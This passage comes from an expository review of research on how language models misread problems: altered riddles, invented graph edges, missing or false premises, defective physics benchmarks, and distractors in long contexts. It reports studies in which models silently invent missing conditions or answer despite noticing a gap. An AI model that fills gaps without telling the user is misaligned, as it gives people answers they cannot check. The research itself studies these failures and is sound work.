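With a trace, both Qwen3 models noticed the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. These figures imply that about 95% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers with a trace came from responses in which it had noticed the condition. That would make rejecting the condition by far the main cause of its errors, but the check was lenient. GPT-4o-mini had to count the condition as noticed if any part of a response resembled any step of the correct solution. Some steps are the same in both versions of a problem, so the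 real share could be much lower.

Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a reasoning trace with the solutions to the original and altered problems, using a numerical measure of text similarity. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the trace went on. This is consistent with the model starting from the altered problem and drifting back to the familiar one.

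In other cases, the first words of a reasoning trace may already determine how the model handles the problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines distilled reasoning models, which learn from traces written by a stronger model. The strategy these models chose depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. Starting the trace with a different word, such as "Let" or "To", could change its structure, length and accuracy.

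Reasoning traces don't always hurt performance. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. But these models differ in more than their traces, so comparing one model with its thinking switched on and off is better evidence about the traces. In those comparisons, the effect of thinking ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a loss of 30 points for Qwen3-32B.

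The maths half of ReasoningTrap is less reliable than the puzzles. Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original problems from AIME, an American school competition, and 30% of the altered ones, but some of the answer keys are wrong. One altered problem asks for all *x* ≠ 1 with

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2

and its key gives *x* = 3 and *x* = −1, although *x* = −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction and gives 1/36, when 1/84 is possible. These are two of only six maths problems that the paper prints as samples.

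### Whether the model is correcting a typing error

A reader who sees one odd word in a famous puzzle might reasonably suspect a mistake and answer the question the writer probably meant. Some models do this explicitly. Jang and colleagues found traces that blamed typing errors, mistranslation or faulty input. This suspicion is understandable in the ants puzzle, because "randomly pick the clockwise direction" is unnatural English. But one trace also treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error, which is implausible because people don't type whole sentences by accident.

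Yan and colleagues tested whether suspected typing errors explained the failures by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average gap between scores on the altered and original problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. o1 improved the most, from 30% to 41%. Suspected errors therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap, although a model that disregards one sentence of a question may also disregard the guarantee.

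The lion example is also evidence against the objection. A model that thought "3 days" was a mistake would have based its answer on three years, but the models based theirs on three days.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that it is statistically rational to look for a trick because questions that look like riddles usually have one. They reply that the models still don't check whether the question needs a trick. The defence may explain the habit, but it doesn't make the answer right. If a question seems to contain a mistake, the model can point this out and answer both versions, which lets the user correct it.

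An experiment could test whether a model is correcting a suspected typing error or recalling a familiar solution by varying how plausible the error is while keeping the underlying puzzle the same. One version of the boat problem would change a single word to "drifting". Another would say that the engine was off and the boat drifted with the current, which nobody would write by mistake. The instructions would invite the model to report any suspected error. A model that corrects typing errors should report one in the first version and solve the second, while a model that recalls the solution should rarely report anything and should fail on both, particularly when the original is very well known.

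The invitation to report errors is essential, because a longer condition is also harder to overlook. Yan and colleagues ran into this ambiguity by chance when o1 failed on questions that called the boat only "floating" or only "drifting", but recognised the change when a question used both words. Two words are less likely than one to be a slip, but they are also more noticeable, so either difference could explain the result.

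### What the remedies left unsolved

Most remedies tried so far change the prompt. The table shows how several of them affected results on the altered and original problems.

| Remedy | Model | Altered problems | Original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that the problem is correct | o1 | 30% → 41% | 86% → 86% |
| Guarantee that the problem is correct | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 21% → 32% | 82% → 44% |
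| Best of three hints to trust the wording | Qwen3-32B | 30% → 43% | 73% → 76% |
| Cutting the trace off at 2,000 tokens | Qwen3-32B | 30% → 51% | 73% → 29% |
| Strict instructions for solving and checking | Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% → 56% | not reported |

The guarantee made Gemini 2.0 Pro too literal. Asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the question couldn't be answered without a definition of "fair". Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning trace gave it less time to return to the familiar solution, but also too little time to solve ordinary competition problems. More reasoning sometimes helps on altered problems. When Jang and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on altered problems from MATH500, another maths test, rose from 27% to 39%.

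The strict instructions in the last row, from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, tell the model to read the problem twice, list what it states, avoid memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations, and check the answer against the question. All five open-weight models improved by 5 to 10 points.

Worked examples helped by a similar amount. Yan and colleagues showed nine models five other altered problems with their solutions, which raised the average score by 10 points. Giving o1 the guarantee along with the original problem and its solution brought its score to only 49%, even though it could then compare the two versions. On problems with no solution, the guarantee and one example of such a problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%.

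Fascendini and colleagues suggest training models on problems that look like they call for one strategy but require another, though they haven't tried it. The training would also need real riddles, because a model could otherwise learn to take every riddle literally.

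## Adding facts that the problem does not contain

When a problem supplies everything needed to solve it, a reader can check every fact in the answer against the prompt alone. Any fact that neither appears in the prompt nor follows from it is the model's addition.

Graph colouring problems make such additions easy to spot. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some of them, called edges. The task is to give each vertex one of a limited number of colours so that no edge connects two vertices of the same colour. Suppose the edges are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, and the colours are red and blue. Making A and C red and B and D blue solves the problem. If a model adds an edge A–C, then A, B and C are all connected to one another and need three different colours. The model therefore concludes that the task is impossible, which is true of the graph with the added edge but not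 of the original.

In graph colouring, an invented edge can only rule out solutions, so it may lead a model to call a solvable problem impossible. If the model overlooks an edge, it may offer a colouring that breaks a rule. The type of wrong answer is therefore a first clue to whether the model invented a constraint or overlooked one.

### Invented edges in graph colouring

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. The main test used 500 four-colour graph colouring problems, each with eight vertices and 14 to 23 edges. Of these, 306 had a valid colouring. The prompt listed every edge, and each model answered each problem five times in each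 of two wordings. One wording used numbered vertices. The other described eight people, listed who was friends with whom, and said that nobody wanted to wear the same colour shirt as a friend.

Most of the errors were claims that a colourable graph could not be coloured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable graphs wrong in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friends wording. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini made no errors in the mathematical wording and only two in 2,500 answers in the friends wording.

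Heyman and Zylberberg looked for invented edges by using programs to scan the responses for claims about edges, then checking the apparent false claims by hand. The programs missed some invented edges, so the counts are approximate lower limits. The reasoning traces of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview are hidden, so only the explanations given with their answers could be checked. o1-mini's explanations were too sparse to use.

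For each wrong answer of "impossible", they then checked whether it would have been right if the invented edges had existed. This was true of 15 of 16 such answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in the friends wording and 33 of 39 from DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematical wording. At the other extreme, it was true of only 17 of 143 from Grok 3 Mini Beta at low reasoning effort, so most of that model's errors must have had another cause or left no visible sign of an invented edge.

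Many responses contained an invented edge but still reached the correct answer, sometimes because the model corrected its mistake. The models most often invented the edge between the two highest-numbered vertices, 6 and 7, or between George and Heather, the last two names in alphabetical order. To test whether invented edges cause errors, Heyman and Zylberberg built new sets of problems. One set contained 400 colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges. Another contained 400 graphs of the same kind that lacked the edge 6–7 and would have become impossible to colour if it were added.

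For almost every model and wording, error rates rose from the original graphs to the dense ones, and again to the targeted ones. The second rise is better evidence because the dense and targeted graphs had the same numbers of edges. Invented edges also became the main source of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, although they had explained few of those models' errors on the original graphs. Renumbering the targeted graphs so that the critical pair was 0 and 1 would have been an even cleaner test.

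Models also made more errors on more complex problems. On graphs with four vertices and two colours, no model was wrong more than about 2% of the time, and most of the newer ones made no errors. Heyman and Zylberberg gave graphs with twelve vertices and six colours only to o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta, both at high effort. The two models were wrong in at most a few percent of cases, but far more often than with eight vertices. Most of their wrong "impossible" answers would have been correct if the edges they invented had existed, except for Grok's answers to the mathematical wording, where this was true of 9 of 24. The edge invented most often was again the one between the last two vertices.

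Wording had a less consistent effect. DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors when the problem was about friends, while Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort made fewer.

When Heyman and Zylberberg compared graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the ones that needed more backtracking. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the errors came from searching badly and stopping before finding a colouring. Heyman and Zylberberg had favoured that explanation in earlier work because errors were more common on graphs that are hard to colour without backtracking, but those graphs also tended to have more edges. Invented constraints could also explain the most common error on the logic problems in *HyperLogic*, which was ruling out valid cases, but the error categories used there would not reveal them.

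Language models were already inventing facts before reasoning models existed. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check 500 finished graph colourings, 118 of which were correct. It rejected 113 of the correct ones. Typically it picked two vertices of the same colour and claimed that an edge connected them, and about half of its checks contained invented edges. When it reasoned step by step first, it still rejected 71 correct colourings. Criticising its own work therefore reduced the number of colouring problems GPT-4 solved, from 16 of 100 on the first attempt to 2 after repeated rounds of self-criticism.

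Newer models may keep track of a graph's edges better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 recognised graph colouring problems behind sets of logical formulas in more than a dozen of 70 relevant cases. In one case, it reconstructed the underlying graph and reasoned about its colouring constraints. This requires getting the edges right, but the results don't measure how often the model invents an edge.

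### Questions that lack a condition

The models didn't need to add any facts to solve the colouring problems. But when a question lacks a necessary condition, a model has to add something to give a definite answer.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such questions by counting valid answers. Let *F*(*P*, *Q*) be the set of answers to question *Q* that follow from the premises *P*, and let *P*′ be the same premises with one removed. The question has a missing premise if

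|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1

In other words, the full premises allow exactly one answer, while the reduced ones allow either several or none.

They made these questions in three ways. The simplest were 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?" For another 300, they attached the question from one primary-school problem to the story from a different one, so that a story about cookies ends with a question about how many pencils someone has. They made the remaining 640 by removing a necessary condition from a sound problem. Of these, 582 came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 58 from a collection of competition problems.

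The table gives results for GSM8K. Length is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that a model writes. All six models except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace.

| Model | Length, complete question | Length, condition removed | Abstained, condition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
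| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a condition was missing, and most of them abstained less often than models that produce no reasoning trace. o1 was an exception and abstained more often on these questions than any of the other eleven models. Abstention also varied widely with the type of gap. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% of the mismatched stories but only 6% of the formulas. When asked only for the value of *a*, it reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

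The models wrote long traces even though they had usually detected the problem. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces step by step and mark the first doubt about whether the question had a solution. Such a doubt appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's GSM8K responses, on average at about the second step. The model then went back over the question, generated guesses about what the user meant and tried out assumptions, and in most cases it gave an answer anyway.

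A model may express a passing doubt without recognising that a condition is missing, though. The figures also cover only defective questions, so they don't show how often the same models express doubt about sound ones.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested models on Fan and colleagues' questions and others on history, mathematics, science and medical diagnosis. They counted a gap as detected only if the model's trace explicitly identified information as missing or ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 53% of cases and abstained in 21%. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces detected it in 45% and abstained in 19%.

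Out of 100 defective questions, then, the first model abstained on 21, noticed the gap but answered anyway on 32, and did not notice it on 47. Answering anyway after noticing the gap is a failure, but for both models it accounts for fewer unsupported answers than not noticing.

Telling the models to first check whether they had all the necessary information raised abstention to 66% and 53%, but lowered accuracy on complete questions by about three points. Training the models to decide whether a question is answerable before solving it raised abstention further, to 72% and 89%.

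### What a good answer looks like

Some responses to an incomplete question are more helpful than abstaining. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank and score five types of response. One of their examples began as a complete problem about a ten-question contest, where a correct answer earns 5 points and an incorrect one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29. If she gets *c* right, then 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so *c* = 7. The altered version replaces the point values with a statement that correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them.

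The problem now has no single answer. With 4 points for each correct answer and 7 points off for each incorrect one, Olivia would need nine correct answers to score 29. The responses in the table are invented to illustrate the five types.

| Type of response | Score | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Silent invention | 0 | "She got 7 right." |
| Stated assumption | 25 | "Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and 2 off for an incorrect one, she got 7 right." |
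| Abstention | 50 | "The question doesn't give enough information." |
| Conditional answer | 75 | "If a correct answer earns *a* points and an incorrect one costs *b*, she got (29 + 10*b*) / (*a* + *b*) right." |
| Request for the condition | 100 | "How many points does each answer add or subtract?" |

On 274 such questions, GPT-5 averaged 20.07, the highest score among nine off-the-shelf models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.20 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4.11. After training on questions of this kind, the small model Qwen3-14B reached 57.20. The three acceptable response types all score at least 50, so at most about 40% of GPT-5's responses can have been acceptable. GPT-5 also did the grading, but human experts agreed with about 98% of the labels they checked on GPT-5's own responses.

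The ranking is debatable. A stated assumption scores only half as much as a bare refusal, although it gives the user something to check and often an answer they can use. Stating the assumption could be the better response when one assumption is standard in the field. The ranking makes more sense when a wrong assumption would do serious harm, as with a missing test result in a medical question.

A model that answers 7 in the example may also be recalling the original problem, as with the altered riddles, in which case the points came from its training data. *RealFin* (2026), which removes necessary conditions from multiple-choice finance questions, shows how this can distort a test. If the answer key stays the same, a model that makes the usual assumption without saying so can get credit for a conclusion that the question no longer supports. A second version replaced the original correct option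 with "None of the above", and models still frequently chose a specific option. Recalling the original correct option can't explain those choices, because it had been removed.

### Questions built on a false premise

A question can also contain something false or meaningless. Suppose a traveller asks why the 14:20 runs only on Sundays, when the timetable shows that it does not run on Sundays. A model that answers that the service is for weekend shoppers has accepted a false premise and invented a reason for it. It would be better to correct the premise.

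BullshitBench tests models on nonsensical questions. According to Arena, a company that compares AI models, the benchmark sorts responses by whether they clearly reject the premise, raise some doubts but still engage with it, or treat the question as valid. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, the share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models filled the top eleven places.

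In the May 2026 results of *BullshitBench v2*, published by the test's creator, petergpt, the chat version of GPT-5.5, a recent model, clearly rejected only 34 of 100 nonsense questions and partly challenged another 39. But the best models have improved quickly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time.

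Rejection rates vary widely among models available at the same time, which suggests that training choices matter a great deal. But the rejection rate alone can't show whether a high-scoring model also objects to sensible but unusual questions.

### Who is at fault when a condition is missing

Some of Tong and colleagues' questions look more like they contain mistakes than like they lack information. One introduces whole numbers *b* and *c*, gives two equations that contain *b* and *z*, then asks how many pairs (*b*, *c*) satisfy a condition. Another defines an operation for numbers below 10, then asks for its result on 11. A model that silently reads *z* as *c*, or extends the definition, has added something to the problem and scores 0. A careful student might do the same, and a teacher would probably blame the question.

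The same issue affects ordinary tests, which nobody meant to be defective. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions from six physics tests and assign each apparent failure to one of three causes:

- In a model error, the question and the answer key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- In a grader error, the model's answer is right, but the person or program marking it rejects it. One program gave no credit for the rope tension *P* / (3√6) because the key had √6*P* / 18, which is the same quantity.
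- In a benchmark error, the question or the key is defective. This includes a missing assumption if the answer depends on it and a reader can't infer it unambiguously.

For four of the tests, the reviewers examined 250 questions on which the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

| Test | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
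| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures, about 5%, were the model's fault. Across all six tests, Ansari and colleagues count 194 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors. These totals are harder to interpret because in the two additional tests, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers looked for defects in every question they examined, whether or not the model had failed it, and had no individual grades from which to identify grader errors.

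The selection of questions probably lowers the 5% figure, which isn't the model's error rate. For HLE-Physics and PHYBench, a question entered the review only if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it, up to five. This rule excludes sound questions that the model gets wrong only some of the time, but it usually keeps questions with a wrong answer key.

The labels also involve judgement. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. The other 22 involved a possible model error. Even if all 22 were model errors, the total would rise to at most 34 of 250, or 14%, provided the remaining labels are right. Reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI, which may have influenced them.

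GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher after reviewers corrected the tests. Its average rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, where the reviewers removed defective questions, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, where they repaired most of them. On CritPt it rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. Repairs to the questions explain little of the CritPt increase, because the model scored 82.6% on the reviewed problems with new answer keys and grading before the questions were repaired. The scores before and after correction don't cover exactly the same questions.

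A test can penalise a model for correctly declining to invent missing data. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from emission to detection and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, without giving a distance or a speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient. It got no credit because the answer key gave 33 nanoseconds.

On other defective questions, the model may have added an assumption without mentioning it. One CritPt problem asks for the energy of a magnetic system but doesn't specify which of two common conventions it uses, and the results differ by a factor of four. If a model picks one without saying so, Ansari and colleagues blame the question, while Tong and colleagues would call the same response silent invention. Both judgements can be right, because the model could have stated its assumption even though the question was flawed. But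 Ansari and colleagues gave each case only one label, and they chose the question's defect whenever there was one. Their counts therefore show what caused the recorded failures, but not how often GPT-5.6 Sol fills a gap without telling the user.

Added assumptions also appeared in questions that remained after the correction. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. The model left out the complex phase of certain parameters in all four attempts at one CritPt problem, and in one attempt it wrote that the parameters were real numbers, which the problem does not specify. In another question, a projectile explodes and its fragments fall to the ground. The model calculated the centre of mass from where the fragments landed in all four attempts. This is valid only with a further assumption, because the fragments can land at different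 times.

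## Misreading the context when other text competes with it

Even when a question is complete and sound, a model may answer it with the wrong fact from its context, as when a distractor in the timetable leads it to answer 14:35. A distractor competes with other text in the same context, though text can also compete with what a model learned in training.

### How a model weighs earlier words

A language model draws on its context through attention, an operation that gives every earlier token a weight each time the model processes a new one. Many separate units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. A head scores how well each earlier token matches the current one and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then passes on a mixture of information in which each token counts according to its weight. For a token with score *s*, the weight is

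*w* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

where exp(*s*) is about 2.718 to the power *s*, and the sum Σ covers the scores *s*ⱼ of all the other tokens. One extra point multiplies a token's contribution by about 2.7, so a single high score can outweigh thousands of low ones.

Suppose a relevant token scores 15 and 32,000 neutral tokens score 0. The relevant token contributes exp(15), or about 3,269,000, and each neutral token contributes 1, so the relevant token gets 3,269,000 / 3,301,000, or about 99% of the weight. Adding a second token that scores 15 cuts this to about 50%. It would take about 3.3 million neutral tokens to have the same effect. Neutral text has this little effect only when the relevant token scores much higher. If the relevant token scored 10, the same 32,000 neutral tokens would leave it with about 41% of the weight.

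In a real model the scores vary, so every additional distractor is another chance for an irrelevant item to score high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive an upper limit on accuracy from this:

*A* ≤ *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₀) *q*ᴺ

Here *N* is the number of distractors that could plausibly compete, and *q* is the probability that a given one scores too low to displace the relevant item. *a*₀ is the highest accuracy the model can reach when the relevant item gets too little attention. If *q* = 0.999 and *a*₀ = 0, accuracy can't exceed 90% with 100 distractors or 37% with 1,000. To prevent this decline, the relevant item's lead has to grow roughly in proportion to √(log *N*).

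The proof assumes that distractor scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the answer depends on a single item. Real models don't fully meet these assumptions. The limit also depends on the number of plausible distractors, which can stay small even in a very long context.

### Irrelevant clauses in school arithmetic

Psychologists have found that irrelevant information makes some children and adults worse at solving problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested language models for the same weakness with GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, the solver must find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The irrelevant sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father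 twenty years ago, but this doesn't affect the answer, which is 24.

They added many such sentences, one at a time, to 100 problems that OpenAI's models of the time could solve. Whatever the prompting method, the models answered correctly with every added sentence on at most 18% of the problems they had originally solved. But when a model produced 20 solutions to the same altered problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time.

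The best-known example is a word problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant clauses like this one lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and first showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

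Subtracting the small kiwis is wrong because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones count. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, just as it is understandable to look for a trick in a question that resembles a riddle.

An irrelevant clause makes a problem longer, introduces a number and suggests an operation. Qu and Gomes (2026) separated these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* by comparing the clause with neutral filler. One kind of filler contained the same digits as the clause in a harmless description, and another contained no digits. The table shows the accuracy of two models from 2024 when they reasoned step by step.

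| Text added to the problem | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Filler without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Filler with the same digits | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Irrelevant clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Of the 17 points Llama lost, about 1 came from the extra text, 4 from the digits and 12 from what the clause seemed to mean. These proportions apply to clauses that Qu and Gomes chose for being tempting, and a less tempting clause would probably do less harm.

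Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama, which processes text in 80 successive layers, the error arises. They ran the model on a problem with the irrelevant clause and, one layer at a time, replaced its internal state for the words of the problem with the state from the filler version. The replacement fully restored support for the right answer up to layer 22, but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments indicated that between those layers the model determines which operations to perform, and that it brings in the numbers afterwards. In the kiwi problem, these are presumably the layers where the model turns "smaller than average" into a subtraction.

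The attention heads in these layers causally affect the model's answers. Switching off 297 of them reduced accuracy to 2% on problems the model normally solved, while switching off as many heads elsewhere left it at 98%. Qu and Gomes also identified 134 heads whose attention to the clause made the model less likely to use it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for random heads. The roles of the two groups overlap, though, because doubling the output of the heads that favoured using the clause also corrected 33%.

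Irrelevant facts lower reasoning models' scores too, though by less than they lower standard models' scores. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on maths problems with distractors, while writing about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for other people or things related to the one in the question.

Irrelevant rules that a model can easily dismiss do less harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a four-step deduction fixed and surrounded it with irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy was stable with 32 of these rules, and several models, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, still had perfect accuracy with 128. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, while some models without reasoning training remained reliable.

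Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training models on problems with strong distractors improved their performance, including on types of problem that were not in the training data.

### Distractors in documents and conversations

Outside school arithmetic, distractors are often whole documents or old conversations. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to eleven existing tests of document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question came alone or with a random document, a random chat history, or a misleading text that a language model wrote for that question. They filtered out added text that might help answer the question. The table shows average scores for five of the seven models tested, all from 2025.

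| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The last model's 81% drop is the paper's most dramatic result, but much of it comes from how the scores are averaged. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply, and this model scored 0.8% on a tool-use test. An ordinary average of its eleven scores would drop from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%.

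The drop in scores also varied widely between tests. With misleading texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions whose answers combine several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. One likely reason is that a maths problem includes its own facts, whereas a misleading document can easily be mistaken for one of the sources a document question requires.

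Models wrote longer reasoning traces and gave fewer correct answers when a distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the traces, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the similarity.

Lee and colleagues then compared attention in right and wrong answers. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant addition, such as a sentence giving the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. When the model answered wrongly, it had placed far more strong attention on the addition than when it answered correctly. This result fits the idea that distractors cause errors by drawing attention, but it comes from one small model and shows only an association. A model could also attend to a sentence while checking whether it matters. Qu and Gomes provide stronger evidence of a cause because they changed the heads' output and observed the effect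 on the answers.

With misleading texts, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 without any remedy and 25.0 with a prompt designed to help it find the relevant material. Training it to copy example answers lowered the average to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the average from 24.6 to 31.5, and an additional reward for quoting the useful information raised it to 33.4. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers when distractors were present.

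### Whether length does harm by itself

Models often perform worse as their context grows, a decline that researchers call context rot. A longer context usually contains more distractors, so the decline doesn't show whether length itself causes it.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a longer context lowers a model's accuracy even when the model can retrieve the facts it needs. They placed the facts of a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with filler in between. To check whether the model could find the facts, they separately asked it to recite them word for word. With essays as filler and a total of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

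Essays can distract the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, even when they put all the spaces first and the facts right next to the question. One problem gives *x*₁ = 100, *x*₂ = *x*₁ and *x*₃ = *x*₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that *x*₂ was 100, then answered that it couldn't find *x*₃ because it didn't have the value of *x*₂.

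Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler, blocking all attention to it while keeping the facts and the question as far apart as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21 points on the multiple-choice problems and 50 points on adding three numbers from a list. Mistral-7B lost 12 and 34 points. Since the models could not attend to the filler, the researchers concluded that length alone had caused the loss.

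Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval, the task of finding a fact in the context. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked the model for the code, keeping the text's length and the statement's position fixed and varying only the surrounding text. That text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing (statements in the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns). The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

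| Surrounding text | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 32,000 | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 32,000 | 48–54% |
| Competing statements | 8,000 to 32,000 | 11–21% |

If masking measured the effect of length, visible filler of the same length should do at least as much harm, but it did almost none. According to Liu, masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering that does not occur in training, and this gap causes the loss that Du and colleagues attributed to length.

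Padding with blank spaces may also be a poor way to measure the effect of length. On the kind of multiple-choice problems Du and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but 36.0% with blank spaces.

The drop in accuracy caused by competing statements is harder to interpret. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some statements gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% with no competing statements and 25% to 52% with at least one. But nothing in the context marks 4821 as the right code, so if the text gives two codes for the river, the question has no single answer, and choosing between them at random would be right half the time. Much of the drop may therefore come from the ambiguity of the question, and a model that gives the other code hasn't necessarily misread the context.

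Statements about other nouns did little harm at these lengths. Liu couldn't test them without rivals in longer contexts because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one.

Ghaffari and colleagues ran a fairer test of competition, in which exactly one of 300 records answered the question. The context was always about 20,000 tokens long. With unrelated filler, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were right every time. When all the records had the same format but described different people or things, their accuracy fell to 88.9% and 96.7%, though only Claude's decline was statistically reliable. Records that shared a surname with the right one lowered accuracy less than records that shared its format, perhaps because the models could still tell them apart by first name. Competition thus affects larger models even when the question has one answer, but far less than in Liu's test.

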